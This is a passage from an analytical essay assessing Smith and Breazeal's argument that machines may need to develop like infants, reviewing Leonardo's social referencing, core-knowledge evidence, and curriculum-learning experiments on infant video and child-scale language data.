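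An episode begins when someone shows Leonardo a new toy. The robot has no feeling stored for the toy, so it tags the toy as novel, which puts its emotion system into a state of mild anxiety. This makes the robot more likely to look at the person's face. The person, seeing that the robot is wary, often tries to make it comfortable with the toy. The robot reads the person's expression and stores the resulting valence with the toy. It explores the toy if the valence is positive and avoids it if the valence is negative. The stored valence also affects what the robot does the next time it sees the toy.

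Thomaz and colleagues describe the robot's behavior as similar to that of human infants. Smith and Breazeal add that people who didn't know how the robot worked reacted to it in natural and helpful ways. They don't report how many people took part, or how often the robot attached the right feeling to the right toy. Breazeal's 2009 review includes such figures for other experiments with Leonardo. In one, 18 people taught the robot which building blocks to use by moving them toward or away from it, and it learned the rule in 33 of 36 attempts. The review has no such figures for social referencing, so the most advanced of the three abilities has the least published evidence.

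### Sorting the parts

The table separates what the builders supplied from what the robot acquired through interaction.

| Ability | Supplied by the builders | Learned by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Facial imitation | Face tracker, basic poses, three face regions, timing test, search method | Which of its joint angles match a person's expression |
| Emotional empathy | Emotion system, link from its own expression to valence and arousal, responses to tone of voice | Which expressions in other people go with which of its own states |
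| Social referencing | Attention system, gaze following, memory for feelings about objects, anxiety at new things, tendency to look at a face | How to feel about a particular toy |

Everything in the right-hand column is a match between two things the robot could already represent. It did not have to discover that faces matter, that feelings can be positive or negative, or that other people attend to things. But the learned parts build on one another. The robot needs its facial translation to learn what a smile means, and it must know that before it can learn from someone's smile that a toy is safe. The 2004 design also uses the same kind of simple association twice, first to give expressions a value and then to give toys one. This is a fair example of Smith and Breazeal's principle of overlapping tasks.

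It is less clear that social referencing "emerged", as Smith and Breazeal put it. Breazeal and colleagues began with four abilities that psychologists thought an infant needed before it could use social referencing: understanding an emotional message, evaluating events for itself, working out what the other person is referring to, and connecting the message to that thing. They then designed a way for the robot to do each. No single part of the program contains the whole skill, but the builders knew that the parts together would produce it.

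Smith and Breazeal's strongest statement on this point is that "neither social referencing nor joint attention are isolated or modularized skills" in the robot. They say both came from combining earlier achievements. This is partly true of social referencing, which uses two things the robot has learned. But joint attention, in which two partners attend to the same thing and at least one follows the other's attention, makes no use of the robot's facial imitation, and the robot doesn't learn to follow a gaze. In the 2004 paper, Breazeal and colleagues distinguish their robot from others that just look where a person is looking. Following the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, they designed it so that joint attention is "explicitly represented as a mental state", with separate records of the robot's own focus, the person's focus and the topic they share.

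Smith and Breazeal are right that joint attention isn't isolated. The person's gaze is one term in the sum that directs all of the robot's attention, along with color, movement and other cues. But a component can be connected to others and still have been designed by an engineer for its purpose. Ian Fasel and colleagues, for example, had worked on a developmental alternative, a robot that learned to follow people's gaze because it found that interesting things tended to be where people were looking.

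Smith and Breazeal could reply that infants don't start from nothing either. They list the systems Leonardo had before it learned to imitate, and their claim is about what happens when such systems work together in a task with another person. This defense is reasonable, and the facial translation supports it, because the robot found the match between the two faces by playing with someone, and neither its tracker nor its joint sensors contained that match. But the more initial structure they allow, the less the robot supports their view over rival ones. Spelke and Kinzler also think that children learn a great deal, but starting with some innate knowledge of objects and agents. A robot that begins with a face detector and a way of representing other people's attention fits that description quite well.

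Engineers can find out how much of this structure is necessary by leaving some of it out. *Development of first social referencing skills* describes a robot head that has no parts dedicated to social interaction in its sensory-motor system and doesn't represent its partner as an agent. It learns to recognize facial expressions and to use social referencing, provided that the person responds to its expressions with some empathy. The person therefore supplies much of the social understanding that Leonardo's builders programmed into their robot.

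## Must a machine develop to become intelligent?

Smith and Breazeal end their article with an argument from evolution, which has two premises and a conclusion:

- Evolution produced human intelligence through development, and the most intelligent animals have long periods of immaturity.
- This immaturity is part of the mechanism, so people are intelligent partly because of how they grew up.
- A machine with human-like intelligence may therefore have to develop too.

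Anyone can observe that humans stay immature for a long time. Smith and Breazeal say it is an "assumption" of epigenetic robotics that this immaturity helps produce intelligence, and they offer the infant studies and the robot Leonardo as support.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. Every human starts as a single cell and inherits nothing that its parents learned, so some process has to build each person's abilities from the beginning, whether or not that is the best way to produce them. An engineer can copy the finished result. Once Leonardo had learned to imitate faces, its builders could have loaded the trained networks into a second robot with the same face, which could then have done the same without ever babbling. Smith and Breazeal could fairly reply that the first robot still had to learn,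 but this only requires development somewhere in a machine's history, possibly in an earlier machine from which it was copied.

Smith and Breazeal's comparison with flight further weakens the case that a machine must develop to become intelligent. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust, but aircraft designers used a fixed wing for lift and an engine for thrust. Someone could once have argued that because evolution selected flapping, people might fly only by flapping. Childhood also combines several things: a large amount of experience, an order in which it arrives, a body that acts on things, and people who respond. An engineer might supply some of these separately and do without the rest.

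### The case for core knowledge

Spelke and Kinzler, writing in the same issue (volume 10, number 1), give a different account of what evolution contributed. They argue that the mind has a few innate core systems, rather than a single general-purpose learner or hundreds of specialized devices, and suggest that there may be another core system for social partners. The object system has three principles: objects move as connected wholes, follow unbroken paths, and affect each other only on contact.

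Some of the evidence is that newborn infants and newly hatched chicks, with no visual experience, can perceive a partly hidden object as complete, so they can't have learned to do this by looking and reaching. Other evidence comes from limits that are similar in groups with very different experience. Infants can keep track of about three objects at once, adult monkeys about four, and human adults three or four. The Munduruku, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers above three, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults. If people learned about objects and number from the particular tasks they had met, we would expect these limits to differ more.

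This suggests that one could instead build a machine with the core systems already in place and let it learn from there. The machine would still have a lot to learn. Spelke and Kinzler think that children change their conception of number when they learn to count, and that even deep-rooted social biases respond to experience.

The newborn evidence is strong but not decisive, because a newborn has already been growing for months. Spelke, in *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), recommends animal studies partly because they let researchers examine experiences before birth. A dynamic systems theorist would count those experiences as development.

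To separate the two views, researchers need to remove an experience and see whether the ability still appears. With chicks, they can control everything the animal sees after hatching. If a chick raised among things that constantly broke apart and vanished still expected objects to hold together, that would be good evidence for core knowledge. With infants, researchers can test those too young to have performed the action in question. Woo, Liu and Spelke did this in a 2023 paper and concluded that infants can infer the goal of someone else's reach before they have any experience of reaching. If that result holds up, infants can't have learned from the sticky mittens that reaches have goals.

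A network offers another test, because its builders know that it starts without any concept of an object. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) describes networks trained on head-camera recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The networks learned robust representations of objects through generic methods, without strong built-in assumptions.

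Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, went further. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 young children, about three months of waking life. The network receives one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. To do this, it has to infer what things look like from the first frame, and use the visible patches of the second to infer how they are moving. The researchers then find an object by shifting one patch of it and checking what else the network predicts will move. The procedure relies on something close to Spelke and Kinzler's principle that objects move as connected wholes, which nobody had programmed into the network.

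The network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. It scored close to 100% on most kinds of short physical event, such as a hand pushing one object into another. A version trained on just 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. The tests didn't cover whether the network treats hidden objects as still existing, which requires memory over many frames.

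These results weaken the case for giving a machine knowledge of objects in advance. They are weaker evidence about babies, since an ability that a network can learn from video might still be present in a chick at hatching. They also don't show that a learner doesn't need to act. Although the network never moved, its video came from cameras worn by children who moved around and chose what to approach and pick up.

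### Intelligence without an infancy

By late 2026, general models with no body or infancy, trained on very large datasets, were solving open problems in mathematics. If intelligence means reasoning at the level of a professional mathematician, a machine can have it without a childhood. But Smith and Breazeal were writing about human-like intelligence, and they describe the goal as machines that "think, plan, use language, have friends, play". Their principle of social coupling suggests that a machine without a childhood would have the most trouble dealing with people.

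Breazeal and her colleagues have built a test of this. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 403 videos of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot. Three trained annotators marked where the robot made a social error or showed social skill, and explained why. In one example, the user leaves the room and the robot continues its face-recognition routine.

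The researchers gave 18 models eight tasks based on these recordings. In one task, a model had to decide whether the robot had made an error, behaved skillfully or done neither. The best model was right 32% of the time, compared with 57% for a human. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so no model did better than chance. Models came closer to human performance on other tasks. When they had to pick the reason for an error from five options, GPT-4o did best, scoring 55% with some worked examples against the human's 63%. Without the examples it scored 39%. Some of the gap may therefore come from not knowing the annotators' standards rather than from being unable to understand people.

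Those models were old by late 2026. In *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, Weiner and Korpan (2026) tried a newer one, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, which Google designed for reasoning about robots' surroundings and actions. It scored 29.6% on the three-way task using transcripts of one set of the conversations, and 31.1% with a single image added. It often labeled unremarkable moments as socially skillful. It scored 38.2% on naming the kind of social ability involved, slightly below the 41% that Lee and colleagues had reported for the much older GPT-4o mini, and adding the image lowered its score to 34.2%. So specializing a model for robots doesn't automatically make it better at reading people. But Weiner and Korpan did not test the strongest general models of 2026, so we can't tell from their results how well those would do.

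Even a large and lasting gap would only weakly support Smith and Breazeal, because it could come from either missing development or too few recordings of robots annoying people. Nobody has given these tasks to a robot with a developmental history, and Leonardo could not have attempted them.

Some roboticists reply that success at abstract problems is irrelevant. In *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2024) distinguish intelligence, which they define as abstract and impersonal, from cognition, which an individual acquires by acting in the world. They say AI treats a chair as a three-dimensional shape, while an agent with cognition treats it as something to sit on. They argue that robots that cooperate with people will need cognition, and that deep neural networks alone cannot capture it because it depends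 on ongoing interaction between brain, body and environment.

The distinction is useful for robots, which have to use or move objects such as chairs. But it protects the developmental view partly by definition. If software can't have cognition however well it performs, its performance can't count as evidence for or against that view. A more testable version of the view is that robots that learn by exploring will cooperate better with people, or cope better with new situations, than robots trained on recorded data.

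### What current models owe to human development

Current models do depend on human development, because they learn from what people wrote, filmed and demonstrated, and all of those people had childhoods. They are therefore poor evidence that intelligence could arise with no development anywhere behind it. But like the second Leonardo, they acquire the products of development without going through the process, so an engineer who wants an intelligent machine can make use of the development humans have already gone through.

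The amount of training data gives the developmental side a better argument. Large language models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime, so children must be doing something that these models don't. This shows that children learn more efficiently, but not that the less efficient route fails. The size of the difference also depends on the task. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model, BabyBERTa, that learned from five million words or word fragments of speech to children. On a grammar test with a child's vocabulary, it matched a model trained on 30 billion words.

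Defenders of development can also point out that companies train their models in stages, first to predict text and then with examples and feedback. But if any sequence of stages counts as development, Smith and Breazeal's conclusion is true of almost every modern system and is of little use to an engineer. Their principle of overlapping tasks is more demanding, because it implies that a learner's early experience changes what it can learn later. Researchers can test this by training machines on the same material in different orders.

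### Does the order of training help?

In 2017, Smith and Lauren Slone took up this question in *A developmental approach to machine learning?* They pointed out that a toddler's visual experience is very unlike a standard set of training images. Toddlers see a few things over and over, from slowly changing angles, and the kinds of scenes they see change as they grow. Smith and Slone proposed that this order and repetition help children learn to recognize objects.

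Six years later, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, including Smith, tested the effect of order directly in *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (2023). They used about 40 hours of head-camera recordings from each of three groups of infants, aged 2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months. They trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the videos, in three stages of equal length. Some networks saw the videos in order from the youngest infants to the oldest, some in reverse, and others in a random mixture throughout. Another set of networks started with recordings from adults, then moved on to the two older groups of infants.

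The researchers then checked whether videos of the same action produced similar internal representations in a network. The table shows how often a video's closest match showed the same action, averaged over three training runs.

| Training order | Handling everyday objects (10 actions) | YouTube clips (101 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest to oldest | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| Random mixture | 20.7% | 22.8% |
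| Adults, then older infants | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Oldest to youngest | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| No training | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The natural order came first on both tests, but it beat the random mixture by less than 1.5 points. It helped mostly early in training, when its advantage was much larger. After one stage, networks trained on the youngest infants' videos scored 19.3% on the YouTube clips, against 12.5% for those trained on the mixture. The youngest infants' views are simpler and change more slowly, and when the researchers matched the age groups for these properties, much of the difference between the natural and reversed orders disappeared. That difference also shrank with longer training, and with a different training algorithm, networks trained in the two orders recognized toys about equally well.

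Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, changed the quality of the images instead. Newborns have blurry vision and see little color, so the researchers trained networks on videos of objects that gradually became sharper and more colorful. For the color schedule alone, they report error scores on distorted pictures of 84.8 for the natural order, 87.3 for a shuffled order, 90.8 for full color throughout, and 94.1 for the reverse order.

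The reversed network is at a disadvantage because it finishes its training on nearly gray images and then has to recognize colored ones. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by ending with the same ordinary training for every network. The networks spent only the first 30% of training on the infant schedule or a shuffled version of it. The images came from one child's head camera. Across four kinds of network, those trained in the infant order scored about 3 to 16 percentage points higher than those trained in the shuffled order at recognizing objects in the child's surroundings, and 3 to 7 points higher at judging depth.

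This is the clearest evidence that an infant-like order can help a machine, but ordinary training alone sometimes did better. It scored slightly higher on clear photographs from a standard collection for two of the four networks, and much higher on silhouettes for one network (54% against 41%). Cai and colleagues also chose the 30% share because it worked best, which may make their method look better than it is. They go too far in suggesting that their results show depth perception isn't innate in infants. Their networks started without depth perception, so they had to learn it whether or not infants do.

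Encountering events in order can also make learning harder. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to match words to pictures using 221 hours of one child's recordings. The networks had to pick the right picture out of four, so guessing would give 25%. A standard method that went through the recordings once, in order, scored 27.5%. Their own system, which replayed earlier material from memory, scored 43.4%. A network that cycled 400 times through shuffled data scored 57.3%.

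The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the shuffled network had so much more practice, but it does show that a standard network learns little from a chronological stream if it can't revisit the past. The memory also had to be large. By default it could hold the equivalent of 60% of the video, and when the researchers cut this to 12%, the score fell to 38.5%.

Results for language are weaker. The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), ordering the material by hand has not consistently improved the models. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared random order with several others, including one that goes from speech to children, through conversation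 and film subtitles, to simple encyclopedia articles and books. They also ordered examples by how much each influenced the model's predictions. The 2026 review concludes that orders based on the model's own learning can make a substantial difference, though they may not resemble anything a child experiences.

Training on child-like material does not help any more reliably than training in a child-like order. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on speech to children usually did worse on grammar than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. The BabyLM paper on dialogue reports that neither dialogue nor "developmentally inspired reinforcement learning" was enough to produce a model that communicates well.

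The null results count against the hope that engineers could get the benefits of childhood just by rearranging the data. They don't count against Smith and Breazeal's principles of coordination and social coupling, because these language models received only text and couldn't point at a cup or see a parent's face.

The video experiments don't test action either, since every network learned from recordings that someone else had made. Richard Held and Alan Hein, whom Smith and Breazeal cite, separated the effects of action and vision in kittens in 1963. One kitten walked around and pulled another in a small carriage, so that both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked went on to judge depth normally. A similar test for machines would let one robot explore, then train an identical robot on the first one's recordings. If the second robot learned just as much, acting would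 be valuable for the data it produces, which engineers could collect in other ways.

### Smith's and Breazeal's later work

In a 2023 paper, Smith, Sheybani and their co-authors make a more limited claim about machines than the 2007 article did. They argue that infants generate high-quality training data, and that the earliest experiences constrain what a learner can get from later ones. They offer engineers "a road map for training computer vision systems more efficiently". A more efficient method would be useful even if others also work, so they don't need to claim that theirs is the only one. On the *ModelVsBaby* project page, which lists Smith as a collaborator, an Indiana University laboratory similarly suggests that builders of human-like vision systems should consider "not only what data to train on, but when to see it".

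Breazeal's work on SHREC is further from the 2007 program. ChatGPT powered the robot in one of the three studies behind the dataset, and in another, researchers hand-scripted seven kinds of exercise for the robot, such as practicing gratitude. Jibo can turn toward a speaker's face, but it has no arms and can't move around, so it could not have had the history of reaching and handling that Smith and Breazeal describe. Breazeal and her colleagues hope that the annotated conversations will help developers train more socially capable robots. A robot trained this way would learn from people's judgments of other robots' mistakes and might not have to make them itself.
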